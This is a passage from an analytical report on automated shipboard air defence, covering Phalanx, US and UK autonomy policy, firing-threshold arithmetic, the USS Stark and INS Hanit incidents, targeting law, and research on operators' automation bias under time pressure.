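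Phalanx, the gun that saved Gravely, is the last defence on many warships and the simplest example of delegation. The US Navy has used it since 1980. The six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun sits on a mount with its own search and tracking radars and performs the whole sequence by itself, from searching for targets to checking whether it has destroyed them. When the search radar finds an approaching object, the computer checks whether the range is shrinking, whether the speed lies between set limits and whether the object could still turn enough to hit the ship. If all three conditions are met, the gun aims and fires up to 75 rounds a second. The tracking radar follows both the target and the outgoing bullets, and the computer corrects the aim to bring them together.

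The Phalanx gun can hit a missile only within about a mile. In automatic mode it fires without an order. In manual mode it finds and tracks the target, but an operator must press a button to fire. A supersonic missile crosses the last mile in two seconds, which leaves the operator almost no time to press it. Holding the gun back also carries risk. In May 1987, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Stark was in standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

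Phalanx does not send IFF queries. Its tests are purely kinematic, like the threat scores in the previous section, so it treats a friendly aircraft that meets them as a target. Its short range makes this more tolerable, because friendly pilots can be told to stay more than a mile from a ship, but the gun has still hit the wrong objects.

### Deciding in advance

An officer who switches on an automatic mode has not handed over the decision to fire so much as made it early. Suppose a crew activates this invented doctrine statement:

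- The track is within 25 kilometres and closing.
- Its height is below 100 metres.
- Its speed is above 250 metres per second.
- It has not given a valid friendly reply to IFF.
- If all of these hold, launch.

The officer who activates the statement has ordered the ship to fire on every object that meets those four conditions while it is active. That includes the missile the officer has in mind, but also a friendly fighter flying low and fast with a faulty transponder, which nobody in the room had considered. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), a news report on autonomous weapons in general, notes that the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where.

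Whether the statement is reasonable depends on the traffic. On an empty sea facing a hostile coast, almost nothing but a missile would match it. But if the ship is beside an aircraft carrier that recovers 100 aircraft a day, and one return flight in a thousand matches all four conditions, the ship would fire on a friendly aircraft every ten days on average. A crew that keeps the same settings when it moves from one place to the other has made a new decision, perhaps without noticing. The crew must make this decision without the information it will get only once a contact appears, but it has far more time than it has for any individual shot. It can work through the expected traffic, narrow the rule to certain bearings or switch it off when friendly aircraft are due.

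### What American and British policy allows

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on such weapons. According to *Weapons autonomy*, a Federation of American Scientists note on the directive's first version, from 2012, an autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Phalanx in automatic mode fits that definition, though it was designed in the 1970s without machine learning.

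The directive does not forbid such weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a Washington think tank's analysis that predates the current version, corrects the common belief that American policy requires a "human in the loop" and notes that the policy never used the phrase. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires two reviews for most new autonomous weapons. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development, and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it again before the armed forces field it.

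Defence of a crewed ship is one of the exceptions. A weapon needs no senior review if an operator supervises it and it selects and engages "materiel targets" to defend a platform with people aboard against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defence can handle. The exception covers both weapons aboard the ship and networked defence.

The exception removes the senior review but few other requirements. The weapon still has to pass realistic tests, and officials must record why it qualifies before development and again before fielding. Its controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to turn its functions off. It must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or request the operator's input. The people who use it remain bound by the law of war and the rules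 of engagement, so the directive does not by itself authorise them to fire.

Two of its terms, "materiel" and "operator-supervised", are open to interpretation. "Materiel" means equipment as opposed to people. It plainly covers a missile or a drone, but the policy paragraphs do not settle whether it covers a fighter with a pilot inside. The 2012 version had instead excluded "selecting humans as targets". A system counts as "operator-supervised" if its designers have given the operator the means to intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. An officer could use that control against the slower missile in the calculation above, but will seldom have time to use it against the faster one. DoD has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026)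 reports, so outsiders cannot check how strictly it reads either term.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says these reviews put the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The 90 days ran out in early September, and no new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to a Washington Post report relayed in RTVI's Russian-language news item *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*. The 2023 text appears to remain the latest public version.

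NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes a future shift from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be a large change for much of the armed forces, but for more than forty years people have monitored machines that initiate action in the last mile around a warship.

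Britain, whose navy also carries Phalanx, has a similar practice but a different definition of autonomy. A 2017 edition of British doctrine on unmanned aircraft reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that can understand higher-level intent. Phalanx is only automated by that standard, so the government could say it had no fully autonomous weapons even though its ships carried a gun that fires by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* criticizes this kind of confusion, in which the same term means different things to different users.

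The British Ministry of Defence's policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) asks for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can be either real-time supervision or control through limits that people set beforehand. The second form describes what happens when a missile is seconds away more plainly than the American wording does, because it does not depend on anyone stepping in. Human control then depends entirely on which limits people choose.

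In early September 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva was working on an advisory draft text about autonomous weapons. It included a provision that a person should check targets chosen by AI before a strike. American and Russian diplomats had the provision removed on the last day of the session, according to RTVI, which cites the Post's sources. In November, the states involved agreed only to continue working for another two years, Anews reports.

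## How sure must a crew be before it fires?

Even a crew that knows exactly how much time is left must decide how much doubt it can accept. That depends on how likely the contact is to be hostile and how much harm each kind of error would do. Crews can badly misjudge this likelihood even when their equipment is very accurate.

### When most alarms are false

Imagine that a ship detects 1,000 contacts, of which 5 are hostile. A classifier, meaning any procedure that sorts contacts into hostile and harmless, flags 98 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. The crew can then expect

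true alarms = 5 × 0.98 = 4.9

false alarms = 995 × 0.02 = 19.9

About 5 of the roughly 25 alarms are true, so a flagged contact has about a 20 percent chance of being hostile. Suppose instead that half of the 1,000 contacts are hostile and the classifier is unchanged.

| | 5 hostile in 1,000 | 500 hostile in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 4.9 | 490 |
| False alarms | 19.9 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 20% | 98% |
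| Attackers missed | 0.1 | 10 |

An alarm is equally strong evidence in both columns, with a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.02, or 49. Only the base rate differs. People tend to overlook it. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), a paper on detecting faults in structures, explains that they concentrate on the test result and expect a positive from an accurate system to be right, however rare the event. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) gives an extreme example, a hypothetical search for extraterrestrial signals in which 10 signals in a million are real and the detector is right 99.9 percent of the time. About 1 percent of its alarms are true.

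*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives a quick check that multiplies the number of innocent people by the false-positive rate and compares the result with the number of targets the system will catch. When the first number is much larger, most alarms are false, and catching more attackers hardly helps. A classifier that caught all 5 would raise the share of true alarms only from 19.8 to 20.1 percent. To make 98 percent of alarms true at the low base rate, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless contact in 10,000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, reports that most machine-learning detectors of computer intrusions wrongly flag about one harmless event in a hundred, and that rare exceptions flag one in a thousand. Those figures come from another field, but they show how hard the requirement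 is to meet.

The danger for a warship comes when an attack ends, because the base rate of real threats drops but an alarm looks the same on the screen as it did an hour earlier. A crew may still expect 98 percent of its alarms to be real when only 20 percent are. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg may have had similar expectations when it fired on friendly aircraft in the Red Sea in 2024.

A crew can calculate how quickly it should lower its expectation of attack as contacts prove harmless. Suppose it thinks the attack is equally likely to be continuing or over. An alarm is then about 94 percent likely to be true. If the next five contacts prove harmless, an alarm on the sixth is only about 50 percent likely to be true, because five harmless contacts in a row have about a 3 percent chance of occurring during an attack and about a 98 percent chance in peacetime traffic. After ten harmless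 contacts, the likelihood that an alarm is true falls to 21 percent. The calculation assumes that contacts arrive independently and that the crew finds out what each one was. In practice, the crew may not be counting the harmless contacts.

### The threshold for firing

A 20 percent chance of an attack may be far too little to justify a shot, or more than enough. Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile, W the cost of firing on it if it is innocent, and H the cost of holding fire if it is an attacker. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × H. Firing is the less costly choice when

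p / (1 − p) > W / H

The left side is the odds of hostility. As a probability, the threshold is W / (W + H).

An attacker with an even chance of a hit that would kill 60 people would cause 30 deaths on average if the crew held fire. If the contact is either that attacker or an airliner with 290 people aboard, firing reduces expected deaths only when the probability of an attacker is above 290/320, or about 91 percent. If the alternative is a friendly jet with a crew of two, the threshold is 2/32, or about 6 percent.

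Often the crew does not know what the contact would be if it were not hostile. If there is a one in ten chance that a non-hostile contact is an airliner and a nine in ten chance that it is a jet, a mistaken shot kills 30.8 people on average, and the threshold for firing rises to 51 percent. A small chance of an airliner therefore matters more than almost anything else the crew could learn about the contact.

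At the low base rate, any contact the classifier flags is more than 6 percent likely to be hostile, so a crew using the 6 percent threshold would fire at all 25 flagged contacts and shoot down 20 friendly jets. By this calculation, firing is worthwhile because it kills 40 people and saves 147. No navy would accept that, which suggests that counting only the two deaths understates the harm of shooting down a friendly jet. The navy also loses the aircraft, and its pilots lose the confidence to fly near their own ships. If officers treat each such mistake as equivalent to eight deaths, an alarm alone no longer justifies firing.

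The formula simplifies in other ways:

- It counts every death equally. A captain who gives his own crew's lives double weight has an airliner threshold of 83 percent.
- It assumes that a shot always destroys its target. A missile is harder to hit than an airliner in steady flight, so firing saves fewer lives than the formula implies and the threshold should be higher.
- It leaves out political costs, such as starting a war or losing an ally.
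- It takes p as given, although the crew may have reached it by counting the same fact twice.
- It offers only two choices, to fire or to hold fire for good.

### What waiting is worth

The last simplification matters most, because a crew can usually wait a little. Waiting brings evidence but reduces the chance of interception. Suppose the crew is 95 percent sure that a contact is an attacker, and that otherwise it is the airliner. A shot now would stop an attacker nine times in ten. Firing at once costs

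0.05 × 290 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 30 = 17.4 expected deaths

The crew could instead spend half a minute on a further check, such as a call on another frequency. The check recognises 90 percent of airliners but wrongly clears 5 percent of attackers. By the time it is complete, a shot would stop an attacker only seven times in ten. Waiting then has three costs:

- an airliner that the check fails to recognise: 0.05 × 0.1 × 290 = 1.5
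- an attacker that the check wrongly clears: 0.95 × 0.05 × 30 = 1.4
- an attacker that the crew fires at and misses: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.3 × 30 = 8.1

The total is 11 expected deaths, so the crew should wait, even though 95 percent is above the firing threshold. Waiting is better unless the delay lowers the chance of interception below about 47 percent.

If the innocent possibility is a two-seat jet, the same check is useless. A contact that passed it would still have about a 51 percent chance of being an attacker, far above the 6 percent threshold for firing. The crew would fire whatever the result, so waiting for it would only lose time.

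While a contact is far away, waiting barely reduces the chance of intercepting it, so the crew does best to use nearly all of its decision time and fire just before that chance drops steeply. Waiting is riskier when several attackers come at once, because a delay over one contact leaves less time for the next.

### USS Stark

On 17 May 1987, a single Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf with two Exocet missiles. The ship's crew never fired. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the inquiry, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released the inquiry's findings with the opinions blacked out.

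Iraq was at war with Iran and on good terms with Washington. According to an account from the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and flew over American warships every day, and none had attacked one. That record made the chance that this fighter would do so seem almost zero. But the same missions had struck 40 ships, or roughly one for every eight flights, and a pilot who might fire at some ship could pick an American one by mistake. In February, the American staff had told Stark's officers that a deliberate attack on a US warship was improbable but that indiscriminate attack was a significant danger.

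The inquiry's chronology shows how the last minutes passed. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Local time | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 21:03 | 43 miles away | An operator asks to send the standard radio warning; the tactical action officer replies, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | Turns towards the ship at 32.5 miles | Nobody notices |
| 21:07 | Launches the first missile | The tactical action officer sees the turn and orders warnings |
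| 21:08 | Launches the second missile | An operator sends two warnings; a sailor arms the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | About 10 miles away | A fire-control radar locks on to the aircraft; both missiles hit |

The watch had expected the fighter to fly past, and an operator had estimated that it would come within four miles. Even at that distance, the ship would be well within the Exocet's nominal range of 38 miles. The operator who should have been at the controls of the Phalanx gun had left the room. According to the Naval Institute's account, the operator at the electronic warfare console had switched off the audible missile alarm, a safeguard against missing a real attack, because too many false alarms were distracting him.

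The simple threshold would be a poor guide here. With one pilot in the Mirage and 37 sailors at risk, it would allow the crew to fire if the probability of attack were just 3 percent, and it ignores the harm of killing a friendly country's pilot. But the crew had many options short of firing, and each has its own threshold. A radio call to a harmless aircraft does almost no harm, so even a remote chance of attack justifies it. Three days earlier, when a Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz, its crew called the aircraft, turned the ship to clear its weapons, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards the ship, and the crew did not fire. Such preparation also makes waiting less dangerous, because the crew has less left to do if the contact attacks.

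Sharp concluded that Stark's combat system, properly used, could have defended the ship "without requiring the ship to absorb the first hit", as the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported. The Navy reprimanded the captain and the tactical action officer, and both left the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

One attack in 331 missions is a rate of 0.3 percent, so the incident gave other captains little reason to think the next Iraqi aircraft much more dangerous. It did show them that holding fire could harm both a crew and the officers in charge. The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987) reported that within days the watchword for American ships in the Gulf was "defend yourselves", although their admiral said that the rules of engagement had not changed. The Navy had modified them by the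 time Sharp signed his findings in June. But the sentence in the 1988 Gulf orders about not intending to absorb a first attack was already in force when the missiles hit Stark, so a crew's threshold for firing can change greatly while that written rule stays the same.

For the Iraqi pilot, the attack was a false positive. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Declares Stark Was Inside War Zone; Pentagon Denies It*, he felt sure the ship was inside a war zone Iran had declared. American tracking data showed it was nearly 20 miles outside the zone.

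### INS Hanit

On 14 July 2006, the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit off Beirut with a radar-guided missile, killing four sailors. The ship carried Barak interceptor missiles, but the crew did not fire them, and published accounts disagree about why.

A day after the attack, the Israeli Navy said that the interception system was off because Israeli aircraft were nearby and that it had known of no missile threat in the area (Greenberg, *Inquiry*). The U.S. Naval Institute (2006) wrote that the captain had "apparently" turned off some automated warning and reaction systems because of the heavy air activity. The Washington Examiner's later *Don't Blame the Ship* relays a Defense News report that an electronic warfare officer had put the defences on standby without telling the captain. Both versions could be partly true, since the officer may have acted because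 of the friendly aircraft, but the public evidence for that motive is mostly the Navy's first statement, made before the full inquiry.

Globes (2006) instead reported that the ship's systems detected the missile and the operators had only 20 seconds to understand what it was. The timing is plausible, since a missile at 280 metres per second would cover the 16 kilometres from the shore in 57 seconds. But officials told The Jerusalem Post that the anti-missile detection systems were not operating.

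The Israeli Navy did not expect a missile, whichever of Hanit's systems were off. Ynetnews' *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat* reports that the Navy had fragments of information that Hezbollah possessed such weapons but judged the threat "imaginary and unfounded". Crews on two other ships saw the launch and identified the missile as an Israeli aircraft. The report that Ynetnews describes concludes that the missile would have hit Hanit even if the ship's systems had been on. Defense News credited Barak with an interception rate above 95 percent, but that would not help a crew that mistook the missile for a friendly aircraft. The Jerusalem Post's *Intel. flaw to blame in INS Hanit attack* reported that an investigating committee blamed a major intelligence failure and recommended no sanctions against naval officers. By contrast, Stark's officers, who had received a warning, lost their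 careers.

If the crew did turn off the system to protect friendly aircraft, the same arithmetic applies to that decision. Suppose 100 friendly aircraft pass each day, each with two people aboard, and an automatic defence would shoot down one in 10,000. Leaving it on would cause an average of 0.02 friendly deaths a day. If an undefended attack would kill 30 people, turning the system off makes sense only if the crew expects fewer than one attack in 1,500 days. An officer who thinks the threat is imaginary will easily meet that condition, and the officer's error is then in the estimated base rate of attacks.

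The accounts also differ on whether the crew had turned off automatic firing or had turned off detection and warning. Turning off automatic firing protects friendly aircraft, but also turning off detection and warning adds no protection and deprives the crew of the evidence it would need to change its mind.

### Doubt, precaution and honest mistake in law

The law of armed conflict does not set a probability at which a crew may fire. The main legal test is whether the target is a military objective. The *San Remo Manual on International Law*, a restatement of the law of naval warfare that experts completed in 1994, says that an attacker who is unsure whether an aircraft exempt from attack is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. The manual's commentary adds that only "an immediate and imperative military requirement" would seem to justify attacking an enemy airliner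 with innocent passengers.

This presumption only partly fits a ship's problem. It concerns doubt about how someone is using an aircraft that appears exempt, such as an airliner that might be carrying troops, but a crew looking at a radar track is usually unsure whether the contact is an airliner.

The duty to take precautions covers that case better. Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, as Just Security explains. The United States is not a party to the protocol. What is feasible depends on time, so a crew with 49 seconds is required to do less than one with six minutes. Because the duty also covers planning, it can apply to the officer who activates an automatic firing rule hours before any contact appears.

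States disagree about how far doubt should count against an attack. The Intercept (2015) reported that the Pentagon's 2015 law-of-war manual rejected a legal presumption of civilian status because such a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows. The Pentagon has since revised the manual. Better sensors may not end this disagreement. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) predicts that uncertainty will persist because adversaries keep developing ways to defeat the sensors.

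A crew commits a war crime if it deliberately attacks what it knows is an airliner, but generally not if it honestly and reasonably mistakes the airliner for a fighter, even if everyone aboard dies. Lawyers judge reasonableness by what the crew knew or could have found out at the time, so skipping a feasible check weighs against the crew. The state may owe compensation even when no individual is guilty. *Mistakes in War* (2024) examines this area of law and observes that people usually treat such deaths as sad but inevitable. One of its examples is the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

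These protections cover civilians and others whom the law exempts from attack, but generally not a state's own pilots. The law of targeting therefore offers little guidance on how sure a crew must be that a contact is not a friendly jet. That guidance has to come from rules of engagement and the navy's own procedures.

### Hostile intent

American rules of engagement allow a crew to fire on two grounds, which the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for US military lawyers, calls status and conduct. Once the government has declared a force hostile, a crew may fire on its members because they belong to it. Otherwise, the crew may fire only in response to a hostile act or hostile intent.

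The Department of Defense (2023) has released a redacted copy of its 2005 standing rules, which were still current in 2020, according to the handbook. They define hostile intent as "the threat of imminent use of force" against the United States, its forces or others it has chosen to protect. "Imminent" need not mean immediate. Someone at any level of command may judge whether force is imminent, based on all the facts known at the time. Under the rules, no list of actions can define hostile intent in every case. They include examples for aircraft, but these are redacted in the public copy.

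Under other public passages of the rules, American forces should consider how hard an aircraft is to identify, whether civil aircraft are present, and whether the aircraft might be in distress, lost or carrying a defector before using force against it. They should give a warning when time and circumstances permit. The handbook adds that de-escalation "is not required", whereas unit self-defence is an obligation. That wording makes holding fire a more serious error when setting the firing threshold, but it still requires a demonstrated threat. A 6 percent chance of attack would hardly amount to one, even where the calculation supports firing.

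Hostile intent is nevertheless easy to interpret broadly. In a study of the concept in ground operations, Gaston (2017) describes how international forces in Afghanistan killed civilians who had come too close to a convoy, run away from soldiers or tended irrigation ditches, because the soldiers took these actions for imminent threats. An airliner whose route passes over a warship can also look like a threat before its pilots know the ship is there.

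## Do operators under time pressure accept machine judgments, and why?

Calculations of firing thresholds rest on the assumption that a crew gives the combat system's output the weight it deserves. In experiments, people often give a machine's output too much or too little weight, and the same person can do both. Short deadlines usually make people less accurate, but they do not always make them more likely to accept the machine's judgment. The experiments therefore support only part of the common fear that a crew with seconds left will accept whatever is on the screen.

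### When it is reasonable to follow the machine

Agreeing with a machine that turns out to be wrong is not in itself a bias. Suppose a contact is equally likely to be hostile or friendly, the combat system labels such contacts correctly 95 percent of the time, and an operator working alone is right 80 percent of the time. The system labels the contact friendly and the operator thinks it is hostile. If their errors are independent, the odds that the system is right are

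(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.80) = 4.75

or a probability of 83 percent. The operator should accept the label, although it will be wrong in about one such disagreement in six. If the operator instead has evidence that is right 98 percent of the time, such as a clear sighting, the probability that the system is right falls to 28 percent and the operator should overrule it.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who did much of the early work on automation bias in the 1990s, described it as a mental shortcut in which people use the machine's output instead of actively searching for information.

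Operators who check a machine's labels less often under time pressure may be making a sensible choice. A check is worth making only if it is likely to prevent more harm than the delay causes, and this is true less often when the label is more reliable or the deadline is nearer. An experimenter therefore cannot diagnose bias from a drop in checking alone.

Researchers divide the errors into omission and commission. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid raised no alert, as when a crew overlooks a missile that the computer did not flag. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong alert or recommendation, as when a crew fires on a friendly jet that the computer labelled hostile. This division does not quite match the one between false negatives and false positives, because a crew that accepts a wrong "friend" label misses an attacker by following bad advice.

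### What people do when the aid is wrong

*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares people who had an automated aid with people who handled the same events without one. The aid was right 88 percent of the time. People with the aid responded correctly to 89 percent of events overall, and people without it to 84 percent. On the six events where the aid failed, however, the aided group was right only 65 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the unaided group. Since people rarely got those events wrong without the aid, it must have caused most of the aided group's omissions. The aid was still worth having if every event mattered equally, but on a warship some contacts matter more than others, and a few failures on the most important ones could outweigh a general improvement.

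Professional experience did not prevent such errors in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in which 25 airline pilots missed about half of the events that the automation failed to report. Those who received a false engine fire warning shut the engine down even though its other instruments read normally, and many later remembered supporting indications that had never appeared.

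An aid's effect on operators depends largely on whether it presents evidence or recommends a decision. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 participants match friendly units with enemy targets in a simulated command post. Some versions of the aid only organised the information, while others recommended what to do. When the aid was 80 percent reliable, its errors reduced accuracy more if it recommended decisions. When it was 60 percent reliable, its errors reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid. In a combat information center, a readout of height and speed is organised information, while an "assumed enemy" label is closer to a recommendation.

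A better aid can make each of its remaining errors more harmful, because people who rarely see it fail have little reason to keep checking it. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, studied the problem in tasks closer to those on a warship. In a trial of an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, she found that more automation did not necessarily improve controllers' performance and that there was a potential for automation bias. She and a colleague later had operators manage four simulated drones with increasing levels of automated help. At the highest level, the computer acted unless the operator objected, as on a warship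 when an officer has only a veto. Operators did best by several measures at that level, but they also had more incidents in which a drone killed friendly forces.

### Why wrong advice gets through

The cost of checking explains only some of these errors. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, traced errors of commission to three different lapses:

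- People did not complete the cross-check, so they never saw the reading that contradicted the aid.
- They saw the contradictory reading and discounted it.
- They looked at the reading without taking it in, an effect the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing".

Of the three lapses, only leaving a cross-check incomplete saves much time. An operator who discounts a climbing altitude because the track is already marked as an attacker has spent time checking the altitude without learning anything from it. A longer deadline would help operators finish their checks but might do little about the other two lapses.

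Operators are more likely to leave checks unfinished when their attention is divided. An operator on an Aegis cruiser may be listening to several voices on a headset while watching many tracks, and can take in the computer's label faster than the evidence behind it. In a recent experiment, a higher workload made aviators follow automated recommendations more often. The aviators' stated trust in automation was not enough to predict how they used it, so a crew's questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to how it will act in combat.

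An alert also directs attention to one place and away from others. Airport screeners worked with an explosives detector that sometimes marked the wrong part of an X-ray image. They missed more knives elsewhere in the image when it gave these false cues than when it did not. On a ship, an alert on one track could draw several people's attention away from another.

An early label also changes how a crew interprets later evidence. Liebhaber and Feher's participants tended to keep their first guess when later readings did not fit, and a computer's label can supply that guess. A crew that thinks a track is an attacker may take radio silence as a refusal to answer and a turn towards the ship as the start of an attack, though both are common in innocent traffic.

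A team may miss the same error as one person if its members rely on each other to check. The officer who receives a label may assume that the identification supervisor has checked it, while the supervisor assumes that the officer will compare it with other evidence. If three people then report "hostile", they may all be relying on the same symbol. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) tested professional aircrews and found that automation bias persisted in two-person crews. Each pilot may have relied on the other to check, but the finding does not prove this, because two inattentive pilots would produce the same result.

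### Cadets and the public

The most direct recent test with people entering military service is an experiment that Kahn and colleagues ran in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice trials, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most trials, they then received a recommendation that the experimenters attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The main comparison uses the trials with AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer from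 the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice, with no time limit | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate of doing so when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets made less than half as many errors of commission as the public, and the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The researchers suggest that military education helps people calibrate their trust, but acknowledge that the experiment cannot prove this. The samples also differ in other ways, since the cadets all attended one American academy and answered three years later. The public's practice score of 52 percent is close to what guessing between two answers would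 produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

The apparent widespread distrust of good advice in the last row of the table is harder to interpret, because the count seems to include trials in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, one would expect about 524 trials if all those with advice were counted, and the reported total is 516. If so, a cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer, but the problem looks larger than that.

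The same reasoning makes the errors of commission look more serious, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. If participants' first answers were as accurate as they had been during practice, cadets were right before receiving wrong advice in about 200 trials and switched to the wrong answer in 20 of them, or 10 percent. Members of the public switched in about 35 percent of such trials. These are rough estimates, because the timed trials were probably harder than the practice.

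Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made hardly any difference. Relying more on a better-tested adviser is sensible when there is reason to believe the description, but the experimenters had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no better than the other. A navy that overstates how well its equipment has been tested could lead well-calibrated officers to trust that equipment too much.

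In the full survey of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge of AI tended to reject its advice, people with a little knowledge tended to follow it too readily, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. Few respondents were at the highest level of knowledge, since only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

### Does less time mean more agreement with wrong advice?

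Kahn and colleagues put every participant under a time limit, so their results cannot show the effect of a shorter deadline. An experiment to measure that effect must vary the time available and account for the mistakes people would make without the aid. Suppose operators working unaided misidentify 10 percent of contacts when they have ample time and 25 percent when they are rushed. If there are only two possible labels, operators who ignore the aid will agree with its wrong advice at these same rates, so agreement will more than double even though nobody is following the aid. To show that time pressure makes operators rely on the aid more, an experiment would have to find a larger increase than this.

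Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, included the unaided group needed for comparison. Participants looked for prohibited items in X-ray images of luggage and had either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each image. Some had a highly reliable aid, some a less reliable one, and some none. When the aid's advice appeared before participants inspected the image, the shorter time reduced accuracy whether or not they had an aid. When the advice appeared after their own inspection, the shorter time reduced accuracy only in the unaided group.

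If shorter deadlines had made people follow a highly reliable aid more often, their overall accuracy should have improved, but it never did in either experiment. People with an aid also mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so they must have been overruling good advice or failing to use it. These results give little support to the idea that time pressure makes people follow the machine's advice. They do not rule out some increase in compliance, because overall accuracy can hide more agreement with both right and wrong advice.

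Other experiments did find more reliance under time pressure. In a study of computer-assisted pathology, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Their average agreement with the AI's estimates, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (full agreement), rose from 0.49 without a time limit to 0.55 with one, over 280 estimates in each condition. Their confidence hardly changed. The increase in agreement is small, and the averages do not show whether participants moved towards good advice or bad.

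Relying more on an automated aid under time pressure can improve performance. Rice and Keller (2009), whose work is followed up in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, found that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more and did as well as the aid or better. Participants searching for targets in a simulated drone mission also relied on the aid more when hurried, which helped them if it was highly reliable and hurt them otherwise.

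*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) offers more direct evidence about wrong advice. It measures relative self-reliance, which is how often people who were right at first resist wrong advice, and relative AI reliance, which is how often people who were wrong at first accept correct advice. Both fell under time pressure. Participants accepted more of the wrong advice and less of the correct advice, so they had become worse at telling the two apart. The paper attributes the decline partly to heavier reliance under stress and partly to rushing. Rushing fits the results better, because heavier reliance alone would have raised relative AI reliance.

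At least one experiment found that time pressure can reduce reliance on AI advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes an earlier study that separated the time people had to look at a problem from the time they had to reconsider after receiving the AI's advice. Less time to look did not consistently increase reliance, and less time to reconsider usually reduced it. People who have already decided need time to change their answer, so they are more likely to keep it under a tight deadline.

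Some of this disagreement may be explained by when the advice arrives. People who have not yet formed a view can rely on the aid, while those who have formed one may keep it because they lack time to reconsider. On a warship, the computer's label is often on the screen before an officer first looks at the track, so a short deadline could well make the officer more likely to accept it. But if an operator has already mistakenly reported the contact as hostile, the same deadline could make the operator less likely to correct the mistake, even when the computer's reading is right.

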